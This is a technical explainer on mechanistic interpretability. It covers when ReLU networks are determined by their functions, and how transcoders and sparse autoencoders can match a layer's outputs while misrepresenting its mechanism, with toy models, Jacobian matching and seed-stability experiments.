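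Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example in which a group does cancel. Three neurons with $v_j=1$ have input weights $(1,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, which sum to zero. Flipping all three and adjusting the constant gives a different network with the same function. Ramakrishnan proves that, once redundant neurons are removed, the identity for flipping a neuron is the only remaining source of ambiguity in these networks. The paper also proves that networks determined by their functions are dense, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to the weights of any network can produce one. An MLP has many outputs, so the terms would have to cancel in all of them at once, which is impossible if the group's output directions are linearly independent.

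Minimal size alone doesn't guarantee uniqueness. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+x_2$ bends only at $x_1=0$, but a network without a separate linear term needs two more neurons to produce $x_2$:

$$x_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-r)-\mathrm{ReLU}(r-x_2)+r .$$

This holds for every $r$, so there are infinitely many minimal networks. Dereich and Kassing showed that a function with $n$ boundaries needs $n$, $n+1$ or $n+2$ neurons, and that such a continuous family exists whenever it needs $n+2$. By contrast, $|x|$ has one boundary and needs two neurons, and by their classification $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is its only minimal network.

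An SAE is trained to reproduce its input. This target function is linear, so where the SAE's features switch on is determined by the sparsity rule and the data. A transcoder trained on a ReLU MLP, by contrast, can match the boundaries where the MLP's neurons switch on or off.

The guarantees are weaker for deeper networks. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every architecture with at least two units in the input layer and each hidden layer includes some networks that are determined by the functions they compute. It also constructs deep networks from which no neuron can be removed, but whose weights can still vary continuously without changing the function. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) estimates how often randomly initialised networks lack this extra freedom. Its experiments indicate that the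 probability falls towards 0 with depth and rises towards 1 with width and input dimension.

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not. This is another reason to train on one layer at a time, since matching each layer's map can determine details that matching only the final output leaves open.

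### Skip transcoders

A skip transcoder adds a linear path from input to output:

$$T(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i+b_d+W_s x .$$

The matrix $W_s$ is learned with the rest and carries no sparsity penalty. The features no longer have to produce the linear part of the layer's map, which can be expensive for them. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+x_2$ now needs one feature instead of three, and $|x|$ needs one instead of two, because

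$$|x|=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-x .$$

Without the skip connection, each nonzero input activates exactly one of the two features, so the L0 is 1. With it, the L0 is 0.5 if $x$ is positive half the time.

The skip connection also removes the requirement that made the two-neuron network unique. Any linear term left by a flipped feature can go into $W_s$, so $|x|=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)+x$ is also exact. In general, a function with $n$ boundaries has $2^n$ exact versions with one feature per boundary, one for each choice of which side each feature is active on. The two versions of $|x|$ have skip weights −1 and 1, so a researcher who looked only at the skip connection would conclude that the layer negates its input in one case and copies it in the other.

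We can use sparsity to choose between the sides, but the choice depends on how we measure it. Suppose $x$ is close to 10 on 20% of tokens and close to −1 on the rest. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is active on 20% of tokens and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ on 80%, so L0 favours $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. With decoder directions of length one, the average activation is $2\times10\times0.2=4$ for the positive side and $2\times1\times0.8=1.6$ for the negative side, so an L1 penalty favours $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

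The separation between weights and text still holds, because $W_s$ is fixed after training. But the skip connection is dense, so it can link every earlier feature to every later one, and these links pass through no feature that a researcher could interpret.

### Conditions that trained transcoders violate

Transcoders depart from the conditions of the uniqueness results partly by design. A ReLU transcoder that matched a ReLU MLP on every input would need at least one feature at the boundary of every neuron. Suppose an MLP has 3,072 neurons, as in each layer of GPT-2 small, and each neuron has its own boundary and is active on 10% of tokens. An exact transcoder would then have an L0 of at least 307, even if each feature were active on the less active side of its boundary. A transcoder with 50 active features must therefore make errors or rely on some inputs never occurring. Transcoders are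 trained because individual neurons are hard to interpret, and an exact transcoder would have to reproduce those neurons' boundaries.

Once errors are allowed, bends no longer identify features. The functions

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\epsilon)+\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x+\epsilon)$$

never differ by more than $\epsilon/2$, but one has a single feature and the other has two. GPT-2 and Pythia also use a smooth relative of the ReLU called GELU, so their MLPs have no sharp boundaries to recover. The position of each feature's boundary then depends on how training spreads the approximation error.

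The theorem in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) covers two networks with the same number of neurons in every layer, but a transcoder is usually much wider than the MLP. With extra features, a transcoder can split a feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ into two features, $0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ and $0.7\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$, with the same decoder direction, and its output doesn't change. An L0 penalty discourages this split, but an L1 penalty doesn't, because it is the same for both versions. TopK transcoders violate a different assumption of the theorem, because whether a feature is active depends on the scores of all the others.

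The same theorem requires the two functions to agree throughout a region of inputs and imposes conditions on how the networks' boundaries lie within it. But training data cover only the inputs that text produces. In the earlier example of "animal" and "dog", suppose a separate neuron detects each concept, always with strength 0 or 1. A transcoder with the merged features, whose "dog" feature adds both output directions, uses a different mechanism from the MLP but matches it on all the data. Inputs on which the two strengths varied independently would reveal the difference, but the data contain none.

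### A test with known neurons

To compare learned features with known ones, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model whose MLP neurons are themselves sparse. It has five layers, represents each token with 256 numbers and learned from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight most active at each token:

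$$m(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)).$$

Every MLP output is therefore a sum of eight known directions. Each neuron has a key, the input direction that activates it, and a value, the direction it adds. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. When a language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict which texts would activate the neuron, its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with similar prediction loss.

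For layer 2, Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the MLP's output and a transcoder on its input and output, each with 8,192 features and eight active. For every true value vector, they found the learned decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities over the neurons. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The squared error, normalised by the scale of the outputs, was 0.01 for the transcoder and 0.038 for the SAE.

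They repeated the comparison with other kinds of sparsity, averaging over three seeds. BatchTopK fixes the number of active features only on average over a batch, and Matryoshka training requires smaller parts of the dictionary to work on their own.

| Sparsity | Similarity to true values: transcoder | Similarity to true values: SAE | Error: transcoder | Error: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.068 |
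| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.701 | 0.411 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 | 0.036 | 0.053 |

The transcoder outperformed the SAE in every configuration. Korznikov and colleagues find this surprising, since the SAE receives its target as input while the transcoder has to learn a nonlinear map. They attribute the result to the training objective, arguing that an SAE can reach a low error with directions that help reconstruction but play no part in the computation.

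In one respect, though, the SAE has the harder task, because it must infer from a 256-dimensional sum which eight of 8,192 neurons produced it. The answer is unique if every set of 16 value vectors is linearly independent, but a single linear layer followed by TopK may not find it, even with the correct decoder. A transcoder can compare the input with each key, as the MLP does. Part of the gap may therefore come from the SAE's encoder. Training an SAE with a stronger encoder, such as that of Nelson and colleagues, on these MLP outputs would show how much of the gap remains.

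A cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Because each true vector gets the best of 8,192 matches, random directions in 256 dimensions would average about 0.24, and directions that cluster as trained ones do would probably average higher. Korznikov and colleagues report only the average, so most neurons might match well and some hardly at all, or every match might be mediocre.

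Rarely active neurons may explain why the error is only 1% when the directions are so imperfect. These neurons contribute little to the error but count as much as any other neuron in the average similarity. One layer 2 neuron, which responds to the moral at the end of a story, was active on 0.03% of tokens. Neurons that never activate can't be recovered at all, but they made up only 3.5% of this model's neurons. If layer 2 has the same share, they lower the average similarity by at most about 0.03.

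The score also doesn't measure whether whole features match neurons. The transcoder's encoder directions had an average similarity of 0.564 to the true keys, but Korznikov and colleagues matched keys and values separately, so a feature could count as a good match for one neuron's key and a different neuron's value. They did not report how often a single feature matched both parts of the same neuron, which would test more directly whether the feature does the same job as the neuron.

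The setting suits the transcoder unusually well. With eight active features, the transcoder has exactly the MLP's form and width, so a perfect solution exists, but training didn't find it. At the other sparsity settings its form differed, but the dictionary always had 8,192 features, the true number. In an ordinary model nobody knows this number, and the MLP is a dense layer whose neurons each help represent many concepts.

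Korznikov and colleagues did create something closer to that case by training a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate layer 2. It reached a normalised error of 0.078, and each of its neurons mixed roughly 150 of the original ones. Training a transcoder on this dense copy and comparing its features with the 8,192 original neurons would test recovery under much more realistic conditions, but they did not try this.

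## Transcoders that match the output by a different mechanism

In the test with known neurons, a transcoder predicted the MLP's output almost perfectly, although its decoder directions were far from the true ones. A transcoder can thus nearly match a layer's output without being mechanistically faithful, that is, without reaching the output by the same intermediate steps as the original network. In two toy models with known mechanisms, transcoders could lower their sparsity penalty by departing from the mechanism. One memorised a frequent input, and another, which spanned two layers, skipped a step.

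### Describing an activation and describing a computation

Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic thinks that he and others underestimated how much changed when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what an activation vector contains. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) regards an SAE's features as just one way of writing the vector, valid if the features are interpretable and their sum is accurate. Both dictionaries in the "animal" and "dog" example meet this lenient standard.

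A transcoder describes how a layer computes, so it can also be wrong by using a mechanism that the layer doesn't have, even if its features are interpretable and its error is low on the training data. The transcoder and the layer may then give different results on unusual inputs.

Olah also points out a limit on how far a transcoder's mechanism can diverge from the model's, since each transcoder must predict the true output of its own layer using only one nonlinear step. He compares this to sorting algorithms. Many of them produce the same sorted list, but two that must also have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm. An end-to-end SAE trained only on the output distribution doesn't have to match the model's intermediate layers.

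His note is informal. He calls it very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

### A transcoder that memorises an input

Olah's toy layer computes the absolute value of each input coordinate, using the same pair of neurons as the earlier one-number example. Each coordinate is zero with some probability and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer learns almost exactly the features $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. The sparsity penalty is the tanh of the activation, which levels off for large activations and so comes closer than an L1 penalty to counting active features. Transcoders trained with an L1 penalty used spare features to learn duplicates.

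He then made a fixed share of the inputs equal to one point, $p=(1,1,1,0,\dots,0)$. With a share of 5%, the transcoder learned a new feature, which adds

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

to the output. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. With $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, for example, its activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, which equals 1 at $p$. A random input activates it only if its first three coordinates add up to more than 2, which happens at most about 2% of the time. The layer itself does nothing special at $p$, so the transcoder has memorised an input that the layer has not. The features for the first three coordinates also changed, rotating so that they no longer activate at $p$.

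The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose the penalty is $\gamma$ per active feature and $p$ makes up a share $r$ of the inputs. At $p$, the faithful transcoder uses three features and the memorising one uses one, so memorising reduces the penalty by $2\gamma$ at $p$, or $2\gamma r$ averaged over all inputs. But it also causes errors on other inputs. To stay off at $p$, a feature that reads $x_1$ with weight 1 and has no bias must give $x_2$ or $x_3$ a negative weight. It then activates wrongly when $x_1$ is zero and that other coordinate is negative. Memorising lowers the total loss when $2\gamma r$ exceeds the average loss added by such errors.

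Olah's experiments are consistent with this. He varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product controlled whether datapoint features formed. He detected these features with a measure he calls crude, the amount a feature contributes along the direction of $p$ beyond its largest contribution to any one of the three coordinates. A feature for a single coordinate scores 0, and the datapoint feature above scores $\sqrt3-1\approx0.73$.

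Language models probably memorise some texts, and a faithful transcoder should then have features for those texts. Finding a datapoint feature in a real transcoder therefore would not prove that the transcoder is unfaithful.

### Jacobian matching

Although the two transcoders give the same output at $p$, they respond differently to small changes in the input. In the real layer, each of the first three outputs depends only on its own input, so the Jacobian restricted to these coordinates is the identity matrix. For the datapoint feature with $\lambda=1$, this Jacobian is a $3\times3$ matrix of ones, because raising any of the three inputs raises all three outputs. The squared differences between the matrices' entries sum to 6, even though the output error is zero.

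Olah therefore proposes adding a penalty on the difference between the Jacobians,

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_T\|_F^2,$$

where the subscript $F$ means that we square every entry of the matrix and add them up. The Jacobian of a ReLU transcoder is the sum of $d_i e_i^\top$ over the active features, where $e_i$ is the encoder direction and $d_i$ the decoder direction. It therefore describes the weights in use at that input, and it doesn't change when we reorder or rescale the features.

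The rank of the Jacobian therefore also can't exceed the number of active features. The identity matrix above has rank 3, and its best rank-1 approximation leaves a squared difference of 2, so no transcoder with only one feature active on $p$ can get a smaller difference.

Computing whole Jacobians during training would be extremely expensive. For a layer with 768 inputs and outputs, each has 589,824 entries. Olah avoids this with a random vector $v$. If the entries of $v$ are independent standard Gaussians, then $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]$ is the identity, and

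$$\mathbb{E}_v\|J_{\text{MLP}}v-J_Tv\|^2=\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_T\|_F^2 .$$

The product $Jv$ is the rate at which the output changes when the input moves along $v$. Training therefore compares how the layer and the transcoder respond when their inputs move in the same random direction.

Researchers had already used this idea to train one network to imitate another. *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks* (2023) attributes the random-vector method to earlier work on Sobolev training, which matches derivatives as well as outputs. It notes that the method still takes a lot of computation for models with large vocabularies. This should matter less for a transcoder, which imitates a single layer.

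*Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) interprets the Jacobian term as the effect of adding noise to the inputs. For a ReLU layer this is easy to verify. Let $\delta(x)$ be the difference between the outputs of the layer and the transcoder, and let $J_\delta$ be its Jacobian. If the noise $\sigma v$ is too small to cross a boundary where a neuron or feature switches, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta(x+\sigma v)\|^2=\|\delta(x)\|^2+\sigma^2\|J_\delta\|_F^2 .$$

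Jacobian matching therefore tests the transcoder on inputs close to the training data as well as on the data itself.

This is enough to distinguish the merged transcoder for "animal" and "dog" from the MLP it imitates. If we strengthen only the "dog" signal on a text about dogs, the MLP's output changes along the "dog" direction alone, but the merged transcoder's output also changes along the "animal" direction. Their Jacobians therefore differ.

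In Olah's toy model, the added term removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated.

A Jacobian penalty still depends only on the function that the transcoder computes. The two skip transcoders for $|x|$, which have opposite skip weights, compute the same function and so have the same Jacobian wherever it exists. Splitting one feature into two with the same directions also leaves the function and its Jacobian unchanged. The penalty can rule out a transcoder that behaves differently near the data, but it can't distinguish between two decompositions of the same function.

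Olah observed that transcoders can also learn features with large weights and very negative biases, which barely activate but still contribute large derivatives. A similar trick is called gradient masking in research on adversarial attacks, which change inputs slightly to fool a network. For example, the feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-0.99)$ has an activation of only 0.01 at $x_1=1$, but its slope there is 1. It can correct the Jacobian at that point while incurring only 1% of the L1 penalty on an activation of 1. With a penalty of $\tanh(10f)$ on each activation $f$, that figure would be about 10%, and with an L0 penalty it would be 100%. Olah also suggested penalizing the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the product of the lengths of $e_i$ and $d_i$ when the feature is active.

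Even if the transcoder doesn't cheat, he doesn't want its Jacobian to match the layer's exactly. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other features, activating that feature switches on all ten. He expects the layer's Jacobian to have one large singular value for the feature itself and nine small ones for the other things those neurons represent. An exact match would reproduce these side effects of superposition. It would also conflict with sparsity, because a transcoder with 50 active features has a Jacobian of rank at most 50, while the Jacobian of a layer with 768 inputs and outputs can have a rank of up to 768. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that transcoders trained on language models match the MLP's Jacobian mainly through features that resemble single neurons.

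### Transcoders that write to several layers

A separate transcoder for each layer must satisfy Olah's checkpoint after every layer. Another design weakens this constraint. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs of a language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its prediction for layer $l$ is

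$$\hat y^{(l)}=\sum_{k\le l}\sum_i f^{(k)}_i\,d_i^{(k\to l)},$$

where $f^{(k)}_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ of layer $k$ and $d_i^{(k\to l)}$ is the direction it adds at layer $l$. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_{k,i}\tanh\big(c\,\|D^{(k)}_i\|\,f^{(k)}_i\big),$$

in which $D^{(k)}_i$ is a single long vector made by joining all the decoder directions of the feature.

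Cross-layer transcoders suit models in which several consecutive layers strengthen the same feature. Separate transcoders would learn that feature again at each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can learn it once, which makes the resulting circuits simpler. With ten million features on an 18-layer model, the cross-layer version scored 0.61 on a measure of how much of the explanation runs through features rather than reconstruction errors, compared with 0.37 for separate transcoders.

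The transcoder's prediction for a late layer may come entirely from features that read an early layer. The transcoder must still match every layer's output, but it doesn't have to compute each output from the previous layer's result. Ameisen and colleagues warned that even zero error on the training data would not guarantee that the transcoder uses the same mechanism as the network.

### A skipped step in a two-layer network

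Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network by hand to test this. Its inputs $a,b,c,d$ are each 1 or −1, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

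If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same holds for $g$ and $h$ with $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only when both pairs differ. Every value has its own direction in the residual stream.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second layer. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the outputs of both layers directly. The other four each detected that the two values in a pair were equal and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. Separate transcoders for the two layers kept the network's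 real structure, since the second one read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and activated only when the answer was true.

The cross-layer transcoder thus misrepresents the network's computation. Its circuit runs directly from the inputs to $i$, but in the network $i$ depends on the first layer's results, so the network can't compute the answer if we cut the connection between the layers. Lange and colleagues recommend this kind of cut as a test on real models. If later layers only strengthen a feature that an earlier layer has already computed, the behaviour should survive the cut.

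### Why the shortcut is cheap

Training produces the lookup table because its penalty is lower. On the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, the real circuit activates $e$, $g$ and $i$. The feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 on this input and 0 on the other fifteen, so it can write all three values on its own. The table compares the penalties on this input, leaving out the tanh.

| What the penalty measures | Real circuit | Lookup feature |
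|---|---|---|
| Number of active features | 3 | 1 |
| Length of the joined decoder vector, times activation | 3 | 1.73 |
| Sum of the decoder lengths at each layer, times activation | 3 | 2.41 |

The lookup feature in the second row has a penalty of only $\sqrt3$ because its three perpendicular outputs form one vector. A feature that writes a vector of length one to each of $n$ layers has a penalty of $\sqrt n$, while $n$ separate features would have a total penalty of $n$. The tanh further reduces the penalty for extra directions, because it is nearly flat once a feature is strongly active. Doubling its argument from 2 to 4 raises the penalty only from 0.96 to 0.999. A TopK penalty counts only active features, so extra decoder directions don't increase it.

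The penalty doesn't prevent the transcoder from learning a large lookup table, because it depends on how many features are active. The network needs five neurons, and a table with one feature for each input that produces a nonzero output needs twelve features. With ten pairs instead of two, the network would need 21 neurons, and a table would need 1,024 features just for the inputs that make the answer true. Only one of those 1,024 would be active at a time, so the size of the dictionary is the only limit. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may matter more in a language model, where a lookup table for a complicated computation could be too large to learn.

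The remedy they consider most promising is to measure the decoder's length at each layer separately and add up the lengths, as in the last row of the table. This raises the penalty on the shortcut, but in the toy model the shortcut still has a lower penalty than the real circuit, because the lookup feature also merges $e$ and $g$ within the first layer. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, this change made little difference to how the active features were spread across layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would prevent long jumps but not the shortcut in the toy model, which spans only two layers.

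### Indirect evidence from language models

We don't know a language model's true circuits, so Lange and colleagues looked for signs that early features take over the work of later ones. They trained cross-layer transcoders and separate per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active per layer. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers. The per-layer transcoders, trained together with a summed loss, had similar numbers at every layer, so the imbalance probably doesn't come from the activations.

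Experiments on a larger model gave partly similar results. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B with 360 active features per token, an average of 10 for each of the 36 layers, and let training determine their distribution. The early layers received more than their low reconstruction error would suggest, such as 13.8 in layer 3. The last layer received only 0.9, and features from earlier layers helped reconstruct the last layers' outputs. But the largest share, 14.4, went to layer 16, where reconstruction was hardest. A version with the JumpReLU activation that Lange and colleagues used, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, also had the most active features in that layer. The extreme concentration in the first layer of GPT-2 is therefore not a general property of cross-layer transcoders.

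An uneven distribution is weak evidence of skipped steps. If several layers strengthen one feature, even a faithful cross-layer transcoder should represent it once, at the earliest of those layers.

The same objection applies to a second experiment, on Gemma-2-2B. Lange and colleagues traced the circuits behind the most likely next token on several dozen prompts, including memorised passages, constructed prompts and ordinary sentences from the web. The share of the contribution grew steadily from layer to layer with separate transcoders, whereas nearly all of it came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder. But each feature is counted under the layer it reads, even if it writes to much later ones. The two sets of transcoders also came from different research groups, so differences in training may explain part of the result.

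The most concrete disagreement is over how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". Separate transcoders had two groups of features for this step, one that promotes forms of "sell" and one that responds to lists of present-tense verbs. The second group also activated outside the licence, on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing it made the model predict "selling" instead, and the same happened on an invented licence.

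Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb features in the cross-layer transcoder. Its important features connected mainly to features in the first two layers, many of which only identified tokens or were always active. The separate transcoders therefore suggest that the model combines general grammar with a small memorised correction, while the cross-layer transcoder suggests pure memorisation. The steering results favour the first account, because directions that the cross-layer transcoder doesn't represent affect the model's predictions. But they concede that the model may use a lookup table here, and that the intermediate step may be an artifact of the separate transcoders.

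### Whether a circuit can be right on every input and still be unfaithful

In online discussion of the toy model, one critic argued that an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions on inputs unlike the training data, and asked for examples of such errors. Inputs with values other than 1 and −1 would presumably cause them. Another critic doubted that the skipped step matters if a one-layer replacement can be correct on every input.

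Lange and colleagues accept that testing on other inputs would be useful, but they consider faithfulness a stronger requirement. They give the example of a model that could compute $x\cdot y$ either by repeated addition or by the method taught in school, with identical results on every input. A cross-layer transcoder is meant to show which method the model used.

The toy network can be used to make the disagreement more precise. Suppose a cross-layer transcoder keeps four first-layer features for $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and computes $i$ in the first layer as well, as the sum of the four features

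$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3\big),$$

one for each choice of signs. As long as all inputs lie between −1 and 1, whether or not they are whole numbers, this gives exactly the same outputs as the original network. If $|a-b|$ or $|c-d|$ is at most 1, both versions of $i$ are 0. Otherwise, both equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(|a-b|+|c-d|-3)$. On the 16 training inputs, both circuits also have the same average number of active features, 1.25. They differ only outside this range. For $a=1.5$, $b=-1.5$ and $c=d=0$, the network gives 1 and the replacement gives 0. The transcoder that Lange and colleagues trained would probably fail sooner, because JumpReLU activations jump abruptly from zero.

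The critics' test can't detect this replacement within the normal range of inputs, but an intervention can. If we delete $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ after the first layer, the original network's $i$ falls to 0 on every input, while the replacement still gives 1 whenever the answer is true. Someone who used the replacement to edit or monitor the model's intermediate steps would get a wrong prediction. The critics' standard covers this case if we apply it to internal states as well as inputs, because predictions about interventions can also fail.

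Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness as the extent to which the replacement and the original respond alike to perturbations. For each prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back so that the replacement's output exactly matches the original's, then perturb both models. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The replacement therefore reproduces the direction of nearby effects fairly well, but is less accurate about their size and about distant effects.

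Interventions can also mislead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) criticises the field for treating mechanisms as equally faithful when they agree in tests, even if the transcoder's readable parts correspond to nothing in the model. It discusses a well-known test in which researchers suppress a "Texas" feature and insert a "California" one, after which the model answers "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Measuring the effect in the original model reduces the problem, but the researchers are still manipulating the transcoder's features.

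The lookup feature in the toy network would pass a similar test. Suppose we subtract everything the feature writes from the outputs of both layers, on an input for which the answer is true. Removing $e$ and $g$ stops the second-layer neuron from activating, and subtracting $i$ lowers the output again. The output falls, as the lookup circuit predicts, so checking only the direction of the change would seem to confirm the wrong mechanism. Checking the size of the change would reveal the error, because the circuit predicts an output of 0 and the network gives −1.

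## Which transcoder features the model determines

We can compare a transcoder's features with the true mechanism in a toy model, but we don't know the mechanism in a language model. We do know the neurons of the MLP that the transcoder imitates, so we can identify the features that copy a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for transcoders on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. When they retrained a transcoder from different random weights, about nine in ten of the features that copied neurons reappeared, but few of the others did. Many of the others still resembled their random starting weights. These results come mainly from TopK transcoders on one layer of one model, and JumpReLU transcoders behaved differently.

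### Features that copy a neuron

The MLPs in these models are gated, which means that they compute

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron takes the dot product $g$ of the input with its gate direction $w_{\text{gate}}$ and the dot product $u$ with its up direction $w_{\text{up}}$. Its activation is $\sigma(g)\,u$. Because $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of the ReLU, $\sigma(g)\approx g$ when $g$ is large, and the gradient of the activation is then roughly

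$$u\,w_{\text{gate}}+g\,w_{\text{up}} .$$

If $g$ and $u$ have similar sizes, the gradient points along $w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is positive and along $w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units with different input directions and opposite output directions. The 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B give 20,480 units.

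A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder directions are close to the input and output directions, respectively, of a single neuron. "Close" means a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the experiment, so the directions can still differ by 45 degrees or more. In most of the 13 public transcoders examined, the neuron features formed a separate cluster.

Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries, but they activate more than ten times as often as other features on average. In a set of Gemma 3 transcoders with 262,000 features each, two thirds of the way through the network, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary and 57.9% of all feature activations for the 1B model, and 37.1% and 82.8% for the 27B model. Larger models have more neurons to copy, which explains much of the growth in the dictionary share.

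With a stricter threshold of 0.7, the share of activations is lower. Averaged over the second half of each network, it ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded 50% in 7 of the 13 transcoders. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features are rare in the early layers and become common about halfway through.

Neuron features are not exact copies of their neurons. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, where a neuron counts as active if it is among the 32 strongest.

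### Training the same transcoder twice

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders with $k=64$ on that layer, changing only the random starting weights within each pair. They matched features between the two runs using a similarity threshold of 0.7 for both encoder and decoder, as Paulo and Belrose did in their seed test of SAEs, but they let several features share the same partner in the other run.

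| Dictionary size | Features shared between seeds | Neuron features | Both | Neuron features as a share of shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

At every dictionary size, 89% to 94% of neuron features appeared in both runs. Of the other features, about 9% did so in the smallest dictionary and 1% in the largest. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that larger transcoders find few new stable features, since a million-feature dictionary had only 22,000 stable ones. However, the number of shared features that matched no neuron rose from 2,200 to 11,500, which was most of the increase in shared features. If we count activations instead of features, neuron features made up 71%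 to 79% of what the two runs shared at every size.

When an SAE was trained on the same MLP's output, with the same $k$ and 262,000 features, about 4.8% of its features reappeared in a second run, compared with about 8% for the transcoder. Learning the layer's input–output map therefore made somewhat more features reproducible than reconstructing the output did, but most features still changed with the seed.

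JumpReLU transcoders gave a different result. With 262,000 features and about 30 active per token, 67,000 features were shared between seeds, but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 shared features matched no neuron. Some of the difference comes from the training code, which also used a different learning rate and smaller initial weights. But a TopK transcoder trained with the same code had only 28,000 shared features, so most of the difference seems to come from the activation function and its sparsity penalty. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what the additional stable features represent. Neuron features therefore make up most of what two runs share in TopK transcoders, but not in transcoders in general.

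### Agreement with the MLP's Jacobian

Features could also be arbitrary in a way that the seed test misses, so Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well the transcoder's Jacobian matched the MLP's. Their measure, Jacobian alignment, follows Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. It is the cosine similarity of the two matrices,

$$\frac{\langle J_T,\,J_{\text{MLP}}\rangle}{\|J_T\|_F\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\|_F},$$

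where the numerator multiplies corresponding entries and adds up the products. Unlike the training penalty that Olah proposed, it ignores the overall size of the matrices.

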